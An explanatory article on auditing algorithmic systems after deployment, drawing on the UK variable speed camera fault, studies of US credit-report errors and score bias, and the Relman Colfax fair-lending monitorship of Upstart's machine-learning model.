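# Retrofitting oversight onto algorithmic systems that are already deployed

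## What changes when oversight comes after deployment

Retrofitted oversight is outside checking that starts after an algorithmic system has begun making or shaping decisions about people. The system might score loan applicants, pick benefit claimants for a fraud investigation or rank the posts in a social media feed. Its operator is the organisation that runs it and acts on its output, often a bank or government office that bought the software. Operators ran many such systems for years before anyone outside could examine them. Courts, regulators, journalists and researchers then used the means available to them, such as lawsuits, independent monitors, yearly audits and deadlines to comply or switch the system off. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Anyone who wants to check them is now in much the same position, because companies and governments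 already use them in search engines, feeds and offices.

The usual tool is an audit, an examination of a system against a stated standard by someone other than the team that runs it. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, add that an audit has to aim at accountability, so that somebody can use it to make a consequential judgement about the system. The terms for different kinds of auditor are inconsistent. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor hired by the company "internal", Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use "external", and *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) uses "second-party". Asking who chose the auditor and who pays them is simpler than relying on these labels.

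### An everyday case: speed cameras

Some English motorways have variable speed limits. Signs show the current limit, cameras catch drivers who exceed it, and the police issue fines and penalty points. After an upgrade of the cameras began in 2019, some were occasionally out of sync with the signs and caught drivers for breaking a limit that had just changed. National Highways, the state-owned operator, reported about 2,650 false activations since 2021, out of more than 6 million activations in total, in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025).

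The government learned of the fault because someone challenged a speeding offence on the M5. *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, Lightwood's ministerial statement to Parliament in December 2025, gives the dates. National Highways told the transport department about the M5 on 10 September. By 13 October, National Highways knew that the problem was national, and four days later it had its supplier stop sending the data to the police. Ministers waited until mid-December to tell the public because they did not want to weaken drivers' confidence in enforcement before they had an approved fix. Lightwood promised refunds, the removal of penalty points and a search for affected cases going back to 2019. Police chiefs had meanwhile told forces to drop pending cases, whether or not the fault had affected them, which meant cancelling tens of thousands of speed awareness courses.

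Chris Ames, a transport blogger and harsh critic of National Highways, quotes the later independent review at length in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (2026). He writes that the company first heard of a problem in January 2025, and that it and others then missed ten chances to bring it under control. Further tests found a possible second fault from the same upgrade. *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, revoked its approval of the camera type, which put 154 cameras out of use.

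This case involved no machine learning. The question was whether the limit had just changed, which is about as simple as such questions get, yet eleven months passed between the first report and a public announcement.

### What a late check has to work with

A fault found before launch delays the release, but one found afterwards has already harmed people. Somebody then has to provide redress, which means finding those people, correcting the decisions and compensating them. This can be so laborious that the operator stops trying to separate the people who were wronged from the rest, which is presumably part of why the police dropped cases in bulk.

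An audit that starts after deployment may also lack a comparison group. An agency introducing a new system can try it in half its offices and compare them with the other half. Once the system runs everywhere, that comparison is no longer possible, and the system's decisions limit what anyone can learn about it. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A benefits office that investigates only the people its software flags learns nothing about everyone else.

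Auditors of a deployed system also have to work with records that weren't kept for auditing. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, normally on historical data. Cen and Alur note that the rules forbid auditors from inferring an applicant's race or sex when it is missing from the file, so those applicants are left out of the analysis. An employer with thousands of old applications can therefore have too few usable ones for a statistically meaningful result.

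Organizations also come to depend on the systems they deploy. When the camera data stopped, National Highways had to arrange extra traffic patrols. An office that has shed the caseworkers who used to do the sorting can't quickly bring them back, and hasn't budgeted to. This is one reason lawmakers write legacy clauses, like those in the EU's AI Act, that exempt systems already in use or give them longer to comply.

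Deployed systems also keep changing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the assessment may mislead within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it while users change their habits. They want audit findings to carry explicit conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail. The same problem arose with the cameras, a much simpler technology, which kept their official approval for years after an upgrade introduced a fault.

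An auditor who starts after deployment does have one advantage, which is more evidence. The camera fault affected roughly one activation in 2,300. If such errors fall at random, a trial of 500 activations before launch would have had about a four in five chance of missing it. The six million activations after launch were enough to find the fault once someone looked.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in 1980. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the motor car, which was easy to redesign in 1908, when nobody could foresee the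 smog. By the time everyone could see it, so much else depended on cars that they were very hard to redesign.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are cheap to reverse. Croy objects that reversibility costs money and that nobody can say at the start how much of it to pay for. A carmaker in 1908, for example, could hardly have budgeted for monitoring air pollution. This is a good objection to Collingridge's general theory, but it is weaker for software that makes decisions about people. Anybody building a loan model can foresee that someone will one day ask which applicants were refused, and keeping a log is cheap. Harms also often don't become apparent by themselves, although Collingridge wrote as though they eventually do. In the case of the cameras, it took years for ministers to find out that the problem was national, and four days from then to stop the data.

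### What the auditor gets to see

What an audit can establish depends heavily on whether the auditor may examine the system's outputs alone, records of past decisions, or the model and its data.

An auditor who can see only a system's outputs submits test cases and studies the results. Engineers call this black-box access, and Cen and Alur liken it to crash-testing a car without inspecting the parts. If two loan applications differ only in postcode and the system refuses just one, the postcode caused the refusal. The auditor can also test situations that have not come up yet. But Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that nobody can try every input, so auditors miss unusual failures, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the system to pass it. Because the test applicants are invented, the auditor also cannot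 learn from them how many real people were disadvantaged.

To audit a system after deployment, an auditor needs records of its past decisions. Even simple totals can be useful. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights into the tax administration's fraud model for childcare allowance. The institute had only tables of the model's correct and incorrect predictions for each group, but its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

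An audit based on too few records can get the direction of a bias wrong. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending, using data on more than 25,000 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia. In one test, the model disadvantaged Black defendants by seven percentage points. When the simulated auditor received 1,000 records, more than a tenth of the samples pointed to a disadvantage for white defendants instead. With 500 records, a quarter did. An operator that hands over a small file can therefore appear cooperative and still lead the auditor to the wrong conclusion. Even complete records don't explain why the system decided as it did.

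Access to the model and its data lets an auditor investigate why the system produces its results. This access covers the model's internal numbers, the code, the training data, the design documents and the developer's own test results. With these, an auditor can rerun old cases with one input removed, or search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a different model that serves the same business need with a smaller gap between groups. Some faults are easy to see in this material but very hard to detect from outside. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when it ranked posts. The company's own data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and other low-quality material. Facebook detected the problem in 2019, and the public learned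 of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Access to the model doesn't show how staff used its output, such as whether they treated a score as advice or as a final decision.

Researchers disagree about how much access is enough. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum and think opening the entire development process is often unnecessary, while Casper and colleagues want far more access when the stakes call for close scrutiny. For a system that has been making decisions about people for years, the records are probably the first thing to ask for, because nobody can repay people without knowing who they are.

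### Counting unequal treatment

The simplest measure of a gap between groups is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 34% of one group and 40% of the comparison group, the ratio is 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. People disagree about how far below 1 is too far, and the main proposed thresholds are 0.80 and 0.90.

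The ratio of approval rates can look acceptable even when refusal rates differ greatly. If a lender approves 94% of one group and 99% of another, the ratio is 0.95, but the first group's refusal rate is six times as high (6% against 1%). The ratio also doesn't account for whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

Fraud detection needs other measures, because there the system picks people out for trouble. It gives each claimant a risk score, a number that ranks who should face a check, and flags those with the highest scores. Take 1,000 claimants, of whom 50 have broken the rules:

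| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Followed the rules | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of flagged people who broke the rules, here 40 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of honest people whom the system flags, here 60 out of 950, or 6.3%. Officials can use the hit rate to judge whether investigators are wasting their time, but honest claimants care about the false positive rate. When the news organisation ProPublica examined a score that US courts used to predict reoffending, it complained about false positives. As *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts, the score wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

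If both rates are equal for every group, the false positive rates usually differ. For example, a second group might have 1,000 claimants, of whom 100 have broken the rules. If the system again catches 80% of the rule-breakers and 40% of its flags are again correct, it flags 200 people, 80 of them rightly and 120 wrongly. The false positive rate is then 120 out of 900, or 13.3%, so an honest person in this group is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in the first group.

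The general relation is short. Let p be the share of a group that broke the rules, t the share of those rule-breakers whom the system flags, and h the hit rate. Correct flags then make up p × t of the group, and wrong flags make up p × t × (1 − h)/h. Dividing the wrong flags by the honest share, 1 − p, gives

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × t × (1 − h)/h

If t and h are the same for two groups and p is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the system never flags an honest person. The operator could lower the second group's false positive rate to 6.3% by wrongly flagging only 57 people, but with the same 80 correct flags, the hit rate would rise to 58%. It could instead equalise both the false positive rate and the hit rate by catching only 38 of the second group's 100 rule-breakers, compared with 80% in the first group. At least one of these rates has to differ between the groups,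 and choosing which one is a decision about fairness that arithmetic can't settle.

The operator of a system in use normally investigates only the people the system flags, so it can fill in only the left-hand column of the table. It knows its hit rate but not how many rule-breakers it missed. It also cannot tell whether p really differs between the groups or only seems to because investigators have spent years looking harder at one of them. Checking a random sample of claimants would answer both questions, but it would inconvenience many honest people.

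### How a retrofit can end

If the audit finds a problem, the operator can repair the system by changing the model, its inputs or the way staff use it, or it can withdraw the system. It can offer redress for past decisions, whether or not it changes the software that made them. It can also relabel the system by giving it a new name, description or legal category while it operates much as before, or change nothing at all.

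These outcomes can occur together, and their order varies. The speed cameras were repaired and redress was promised in the same week, and the cameras were withdrawn eleven months later. Lawyers can also force a withdrawal without any repair first. Birhane and colleagues credit Foxglove, a British non-profit law firm, with helping to halt an algorithm that the Home Office used to sort visa applications. They also reviewed 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, and could not tell whether many of them had changed anything. The academic audits with the most visible effects tended to name the company publicly and then be taken up by reporters, activists or regulators.

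## US credit scores: studying a system decades after its adoption

American lenders have shared information about borrowers since the late nineteenth century through firms now known as credit bureaus. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac built the first commercial credit-scoring system in 1958 for a finance company in St. Louis. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest US banks, finance companies and card issuers used scores to evaluate applications, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). In the 1980s, Fair and Isaac's company began selling a general-purpose score, FICO, which lenders could buy for almost anyone with a credit history.

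Congress wrote rules for a credit industry that was already operating. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave people the right to see their credit file, to dispute its contents, and to be told when a lender refused them because of it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in 1974, now bans lending discrimination by race, sex, religion, age and several other characteristics. Lenders can also be liable for a practice they apply to everyone if it harms one group more and lacks a sufficient business reason. Courts have judged such practices with a three-step test, which has recently changed.

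### How a dispute travels

The three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, hold files on about 200 million people. Around 30,000 lenders, debt collectors and other sources send them data voluntarily. A bureau matches each record to a person by name, address, birth date and Social Security number. Because the Social Security number is often missing or mistyped, the bureau will accept a record with the wrong number if the other details fit well enough. Errors in a file can therefore come from inaccurate data sent by a lender or from the bureau attaching a record to the wrong person.

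Suppose a borrower finds a car payment marked as late that she made on time. She may have looked because a lender turned her down, since the refusal notice entitles her to a free copy of the report. Since Congress amended the law in 2003, she can also get a free copy from each bureau every year. The dispute then goes through these steps:

1. She tells the bureau which entry is wrong and why, and encloses copies of her evidence.
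2. The bureau passes the evidence to the lender that supplied the entry.
3. The lender checks its own records and replies.
4. The bureau corrects or deletes the entry if it is wrong or if nobody can verify it. Otherwise the entry stays. The bureau generally has 30 days for all this, or up to 45 if she sends more information along the way.
5. The bureau tells her the result. If she still disagrees, she can add a short statement of her side, which the bureau must include whenever it reports the entry.

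A mistake in one credit bureau's file may also appear in other bureaus' files. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises people to contact the company that supplied the information as well as the credit bureau.

The third step is the weakest, because the company accused of the mistake supplies most of the answer. If the bureau has put a stranger's debt in a borrower's file, the lender can truthfully confirm that the debt exists. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argued in 2009 that the bureaus and lenders had automated the process so heavily that people couldn't effectively dispute some errors. The process also doesn't start until the borrower reads her report and notices the problem.

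### How many files were wrong

The 2003 amendments also required two studies. One, on the accuracy of credit files, became the Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012). The commission's contractors recruited 1,001 people, who each reviewed their credit reports (2,968 in total) with a trained helper. Participants disputed anything that looked wrong and could affect their score. FICO then recalculated the scores for the files the bureaus had changed.

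| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one possible error | 262 | 26% |
| Got a change to at least one report | 206 | 21% |
| Saw their score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better price tier for car loans | 52 | 5.2% |

For more than half of the 129 people, the largest score change was under 20 points. According to the Federal Trade Commission, one in 250 participants had a change of more than 100 points. But a single point can move someone into a cheaper tier, while 25 points within a tier may make no difference, so the last row of the table is a better guide to the harm. Applied to 200 million people, 5.2% is about 10 million. That figure is rough because only 3.9% of the people invited took part, though the commission compared them with those who didn't and expected any bias to be modest.

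The FTC's chief economist called the results "eye-opening". The credit bureaus' trade association said they showed that errors with real consequences were rare, in a statement carried by PR Newswire, *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*. The same statement cites an official estimate that only 1.3% to 3.9% of consumers file a dispute. Among people who had someone go through their reports with them, 26% filed one, so most people with something to dispute apparently never do.

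The study's main weakness is that it relied on the dispute process to decide what counted as an error. Of the 262 people who filed disputes, 56 got no change and another 109 got only some of the changes they wanted. Some of them were presumably right and others mistaken, but the researchers could not tell which. Corrections changed the scores on 211 reports, but the number would have been 363 if every complaint had been justified. The researchers also learned little about errors in people's favour, because hardly anyone disputes them.

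These figures are now well over a decade old, and they should not be read as the error rate today.

### Testing a model without knowing anyone's race

A successful dispute corrects one file, which then goes through the same scoring formula. If the formula gives too much weight to, say, the length of a credit history, it produces misleading scores for people whose files are accurate, and they have nothing to dispute. Even millions of disputes wouldn't reveal the problem, because finding it requires comparing groups of borrowers.

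The second study that Congress ordered examined the scores themselves. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reported in 2007, almost fifty years after the first commercial scoring system. Its economists wrote that ideally they would have compared lending before and after scoring was introduced, but this was no longer possible.

They also considered auditing the main commercial models, but nobody had the necessary data. US law generally forbids lenders to ask about race on applications for anything but a mortgage, a rule that was meant to prevent discrimination but also made it very hard to measure. Credit files contain no demographic information except a date of birth, and often not even that. The companies that build scoring models had removed names and Social Security numbers from their data, so adding race afterwards would have been feasible for one or two models at best.

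The economists got around this by matching records held by different organisations. They already had 301,536 anonymous TransUnion credit files from June 2003, and they obtained a December 2004 update showing who had since fallen behind. TransUnion sent the names and Social Security numbers to the Social Security Administration, which asks people for their sex, birth date, birthplace and race when they apply for a card. The administration passed these details to the Federal Reserve without the names. This kept the race data from TransUnion and the credit records from the Social Security Administration.

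The match covered almost 80% of the sample, and 90% of the people who had a credit score. The ethnicity data were weaker, because until 1981 the application form offered only "White", "Black" and "Other", and the economists had to estimate some of the missing details. The Social Security Administration cooperated partly because the Federal Reserve is a federal body, so an ordinary lender couldn't have done the same. (The Dutch later used national statistics in a similar way, to check student grant investigations for bias.) Lenders and outside researchers can instead guess someone's race from their name or neighbourhood, but the economists considered earlier studies that relied on neighbourhoods only suggestive.

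They then built their own scoring model, following industry practice as far as they could. They started with 312 facts about each person's credit history and selected the 19 that best predicted whether the person would fall seriously behind on any account within 18 months. The model predicted this about as well as comparable commercial models.

With their own model, they could test whether any of its components was a proxy for race, meaning that it helped to predict default only because it stood in for race. The logic is easiest to see in a simplified version with one component, x, such as the number of recent loans. Let g be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and suppose that

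risk of default = a + b·x + c·g

Here c is the difference in risk between the groups after accounting for x. A lender has to leave g out of its model, so it estimates the weight on x as b + c·d instead of b, where d is the slope from predicting g with x. The extra c·d is the weight x gets as a proxy for the group.

The economists removed this extra weight in two ways. First, they re-estimated the model using only non-Hispanic white people, among whom race doesn't vary. Second, they estimated it on everybody, with race included as a variable, then left race out when they calculated the scores. If some component had been a proxy for race, its weight would have changed, and so would people's scores.

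Almost nothing changed for race. The average score of Black people rose by 0.1 points on a scale where 1 is the lowest rank in the population and 100 the highest. The scores of only about 2% of all individuals changed by five points or more.

The results differed for age. When the economists took age into account in the same way, people aged 62 and over gained 1.5 points on average, and people under 30 lost 0.4. They traced the effect to the length of credit history, which was partly a proxy for age. But it also predicted default among people of the same age, so dropping it would have made the model less accurate. They suggested that a modeller could keep this variable and use its weight from the age-neutral version.

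Recent immigrants repaid better than their credit scores predicted. Their US credit histories were short, like those of young people. The economists thought that including rent payments and credit records from immigrants' home countries might make the scores more accurate.

A component can pass the proxy test and still reflect differences in wealth or job security, for which the economists had no individual data. The average score was 25.6 for Black people and 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, and the race-neutral models left that gap almost unchanged. Adjusting for age, sex, marital status and neighbourhood, including a rough estimate of income, reduced the gap by more than half.

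Black borrowers also fell behind on payments more often than other borrowers with the same score. If the score had underrated them, they would have fallen behind less often. Yet they paid higher interest rates than white borrowers with similar scores, and differences in loan type, lender and location explained only part of the gap, so even a fair score wouldn't guarantee that borrowers get fair loans.

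The economists could compare two commercial scores with people's later repayments, but they ran the proxy test only on a model they had built themselves, which no lender used. The study was therefore not an audit of FICO or any other commercial formula, and the economists acknowledged that building a model in this way couldn't settle anything about a particular product.

The 2007 study describes lending before the financial crisis. For *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit files to census data for a far larger population. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* reports that the data covered more than 25 million people and that the researchers also used tax records. By age 30, 73% of Black people had a payment at least 90 days overdue on their credit report, compared with 36% of white people.

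With a difference that large, hit rates and false positive rates conflict severely. If the groups defaulted at those rates, a lender that equalised both the hit rate and the share of defaulters it caught across them would refuse reliable Black applicants nearly five times as often as reliable white ones. Lenders predict default over a much shorter period, so the real ratio would differ, but more accurate credit files wouldn't remove the conflict.

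### Complaints and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

People who cannot resolve a problem with a credit bureau can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB received about 352,000 complaints across all financial products in 2019, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Credit reporting accounted for 88% of the 2025 total.

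This doesn't mean that files became nineteen times less accurate. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* reports that the regulator partly blames businesses that dispute accurate information to raise their customers' scores, and AI tools that file complaints on people's behalf. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) adds social media influencers. It is hard to know how much of the increase they explain. Companies sent back about 470,000 complaints in 2025 on suspicion of fraud, but one national credit bureau sent back more than 90% of those. The bureaus probably apply very different standards, though it is also possible that this bureau attracts nearly all the fraud.

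Companies closed 40% of the credit reporting complaints they received with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected entry, and 51% with only an explanation. They paid money in 0.02% of cases, or roughly 1,000 out of 5.3 million. Somebody who paid too much for a car loan because of an error may get the file corrected through a complaint, but is very unlikely to get the extra interest back.

Regulators have not made up for this with enforcement. In *Credit Reporting*, the law firm Goodwin counted four public enforcement actions in 2025 over credit reporting, monitoring or repair, while the CFPB dropped six such cases after the change of administration. Enforcement was modest before that too. Mithal, a Federal Trade Commission official, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that her agency had brought just over 30 actions under the credit reporting law in a decade.

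In June 2026 the CFPB changed its complaint system and reminded people to go through the credit bureaus' dispute process first. It has also decided to stop publishing complaints in consumers' own words, as ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026) reported in September. Those accounts had let outsiders notice when many people had the same problem, which no individual dispute can show.

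## Upstart: an independent monitor inside a machine-learning lender

The Federal Reserve's economists could run their proxy test only on a model they had built for the purpose. From December 2020 to March 2024, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax ran similar tests on a commercial model used to decide real loan applications. The model belongs to Upstart, a California company that has run an online lending platform since 2014. Banks and investors fund the loans. The machine-learning model estimates each applicant's risk from more than 1,500 variables, including where the person went to college.

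Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of four public reports under that title, explains why a lender might want data on applicants' education and employment. The CFPB estimated in 2017 that 26 million Americans had no credit history and another 19 million had too little for a score. Upstart argued that the data could show which of them were likely to repay. It told the CFPB that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one would, at interest rates 16% lower. The CFPB published these figures in 2019 without replicating them. It had already given Upstart a "no-action letter" in 2017, meaning it had no present intention of acting against the model under the fair lending laws.

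### The complaint about education data

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a black-box test of Upstart. It had requested quotes on Upstart's website for a $30,000 loan to a 24-year-old New Yorker with a bachelor's degree, changing only the college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, which has many Hispanic students, would have paid $1,724 more.

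Upstart replied that the group had collected 26 quotes over two and a half months, using one person's credit report. Both the report and the model had changed in that time, and Upstart blamed these changes for about half of the price differences. The group disputed this. Nobody outside the company could settle the argument, because they couldn't keep the model from changing between quotes.

Upstart gave clearer evidence when US senators questioned it, telling them that it sorted colleges into groups and used the group as a variable. The eight groups covered roughly 2,700 colleges and were based mainly on the average admission test scores of incoming students. More than 95% of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half.

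Upstart then dropped the test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. In an invented example, graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority college whose graduates average $44,000 is 10% above its own group's average, so Upstart treats it as 10% above average overall.

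The monitor tested only the version with these changes, so it is unknown how much they helped or how many people the earlier version had wrongly refused or overcharged.

### What the agreement allowed

The Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, negotiated the monitorship with Upstart. Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart paid for the work, up to $1.75 million. The fee did not depend on the findings, and Upstart could not dismiss the monitor without good cause. The monitor, Relman Colfax, brought in Sentrana, a machine-learning firm, and Bernard Siskin, a statistician who specialises in analysing discrimination.

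Upstart had to supply the data and documents the tests required. It could withhold source code and any details of its algorithm beyond what the monitor judged reasonably necessary. The monitor searched for alternatives on a replica of the model, then checked promising results in Upstart's own systems. The monitor had far more access than an outside tester gets, but the precautions to protect trade secrets made the work much slower than an internal review.

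The public got much less information because the agreement barred the monitor from publishing Upstart's specific test results. The public reports state only that the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90.

Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. In return, the two groups promised not to sue it under the lending discrimination laws while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused a recommendation, they could end the agreement and then sue, but they couldn't ask a court to make Upstart comply. The agreement didn't provide for a review of past refusals or compensation for borrowers.

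### The three-step test

US law distinguishes two kinds of lending discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact is the legal name for unjustified harm from a rule that applies to everyone, and the traditional test for it has three steps:

1. Does the model put a protected group at a material disadvantage?
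2. Does it serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay? If not, it is illegal.
3. Is there a less discriminatory alternative that would also serve that need? If so, the lender has to use it.

In court, the lender must justify the model at the second step, but the plaintiffs must produce the alternative at the third. Producing it is very hard without the model and its data, which is why the monitor's access mattered so much.

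First, the monitor estimated applicants' race from their surnames and addresses. Someone with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being white counted as half an applicant in each group.

Relman Colfax (2021) explained in its second report that the monitor would look for alternatives if the adverse impact ratio for approvals was below 0.90. US employment regulators use 0.80 as a rule of thumb for hiring, where it is hard to predict how a different job interview would change the results. A lender, however, can change an automated model, rerun it on old applications and measure the effect, so the monitor thought it reasonable to investigate smaller gaps.

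For prices, the monitor divided the difference between two groups' average interest rates by the standard deviation, a measure of how much rates vary across all applicants. It investigated only if the result exceeded 0.30. If the standard deviation were six percentage points, for instance, a gap of 1.8 points would not trigger an investigation, though many borrowers would consider that a lot of money.

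The monitor didn't adjust either measure for creditworthiness. If it had compared only people with the same credit score, it would have assumed that the score was justified and had no fairer substitute, and checking that was part of its job.

### Looking for stand-ins for race

Using a variable as a proxy for race raises a disparate treatment problem, which a business need may not excuse. The monitor tested for such variables separately.

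The monitor first trained simple models to predict borrowers' race from Upstart's variables and scored them with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Random guesses based on each group's share of borrowers scored 0.434. The two main models scored 0.495 and 0.480, which the monitor considered too small an improvement to suggest a problem. No individual variable stood out either.

In the third report, Relman Colfax (2022) described a very different result when the same test was applied to age. Random guesses about whether a borrower was 62 or older scored 0.062, while a model using Upstart's variables scored 0.557. The Federal Reserve's economists had found a similar overlap between age and the length of a credit history. The monitor used their method of retraining the model within single groups, in this case younger borrowers and older borrowers, with and without the suspicious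 variables. Removing those variables changed accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount, so the monitor concluded that they held information about repayment beyond the borrower's age.

The method can miss cases where a machine-learning model combines harmless variables into a new internal variable that identifies a group. The monitor acknowledged this limitation in every report with test results. For example, half the people in each of two groups might have a car loan and half might have a store card. In the first group, the same people have both and the rest have neither, while in the second, everyone has exactly one. Neither fact alone helps tell the groups apart, but the two together always reveal which group a person belongs to.

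One of the models used to predict race was a random forest, which can also combine variables. It predicted poorly, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show which combinations Upstart's own model had formed. Good average results could also hide a stand-in that affects relatively few people. The monitor found no close stand-ins for race, national origin, sex or age, but it could not rule them out.

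### Approval gaps and a probable alternative

The approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021 and in early 2022. Women also had lower approval rates than men, and by 2022 Hispanic applicants had lower rates than white applicants, but those ratios were above 0.90. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, though none of these gaps exceeded the monitor's threshold.

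The parties later described the price results too favorably. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) reports that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities". In the same release, an Upstart executive welcomed confirmation that there were none.

Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores" in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The monitor agreed that such gaps are common in credit models and don't prove a violation. But the monitor still had to look for an alternative because of them.

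The search was largely trial and error by computer. The monitor dropped different combinations of variables, adjusted the settings that control how the model learns, retrained it, and measured both its accuracy and the gaps between groups. Most versions were too inaccurate or didn't help. It compared two of the better ones with Upstart's model:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (lower is better) | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
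| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Loans that borrowers accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart would have earned more in fees from either version, because it is paid for each accepted loan, but the banks and investors that fund its loans would have expected to earn less. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model is exactly right about every borrower, but in a check on loans from 2017 and early 2018, it predicted too many defaults.

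The prediction error covers two risks, default and early repayment, which costs investors interest. Model 2 was practically as good as the existing model at predicting default, so it was apparently worse at predicting early repayment. That matters to investors, but it doesn't suggest that using Model 2 would have led to more loans to people who couldn't afford them. Model 4 would have missed more of the borrowers who defaulted, but was also less likely to misclassify reliable borrowers as defaulters.

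Refused applicants leave no repayment record, so if an earlier version of the model had wrongly refused a certain kind of borrower, neither the existing model nor the alternatives would have data showing the mistake.

### The model changed during the audit

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. But Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was complete, so Model 2 was an alternative to a model Upstart no longer used, and the monitor never recommended it. The search used applications from early 2021, and the report came out in September 2022.

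Upstart regularly trains new versions of its model and generally switches to one if it is measurably more accurate, so there is no need to suspect it of replacing models to avoid scrutiny. An auditor who needs a year to examine one version will often finish after it has been replaced, and asking a lender to freeze its model for that long would leave borrowers with less accurate predictions.

The monitor responded by recommending a procedure rather than a particular model. Upstart was to run the tests at each update, search for alternatives whenever it found a large enough gap, and adopt any that met the monitor's conditions. This makes sense for software that changes often, but it leaves the testing to the operator, and the auditor has to check whether the operator does it properly.

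Relman Colfax (2024) listed what Upstart had changed by the end:

- It adopted a version of the monitor's test for stand-in variables.
- It capped variables that grow with age. A lender might, for example, treat every account older than ten years as exactly ten years old. At the monitor's request, Upstart set stricter caps for unconventional variables such as graduation year.
- It improved the tests for gaps between groups that it runs before every update, and adopted the threshold of 0.90.
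- It improved its search for alternatives and accepted most of the monitor's conditions for choosing one. An alternative that helps Black applicants must not, for instance, create a large new gap for women.
- It developed a new search method, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model analyses the gaps between groups and the main model learns to reduce them.

Upstart chose to use its new method only when the approval ratio is below 0.80, or when a group with a large gap also repays better than the model predicts. For other cases between 0.80 and 0.90, it kept a more traditional search, citing operating costs. The monitor wanted the new method used whenever the ratio is below 0.90. Since Upstart's ratio is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the difference matters. If the ratio for Black applicants is usually 0.85, for example, Upstart would seldom use the new method for them. The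 monitorship was ending, so the monitor didn't verify how well the new method works.

### How much accuracy a fairer model may lose

Upstart refused one major recommendation, on how to decide whether an alternative model is accurate enough. The choice of method largely determines whether a search for alternatives ever leads to a fairer model.

The following numbers are invented, and higher scores are better. Upstart has an existing model, the baseline, and a fairer alternative. It tests both on the same five batches of past loans:

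| Batch | Baseline | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.730 | 0.723 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.670 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.685 | 0.679 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.695 | 0.689 | 0.006 |
| Average | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.006 |

The monitor estimates how far the baseline's average score might move with different batches. This standard error is 0.010, which gives an uncertainty interval of 0.690 to 0.710. The alternative's average of 0.694 lies inside that interval, so the monitor accepts the alternative.

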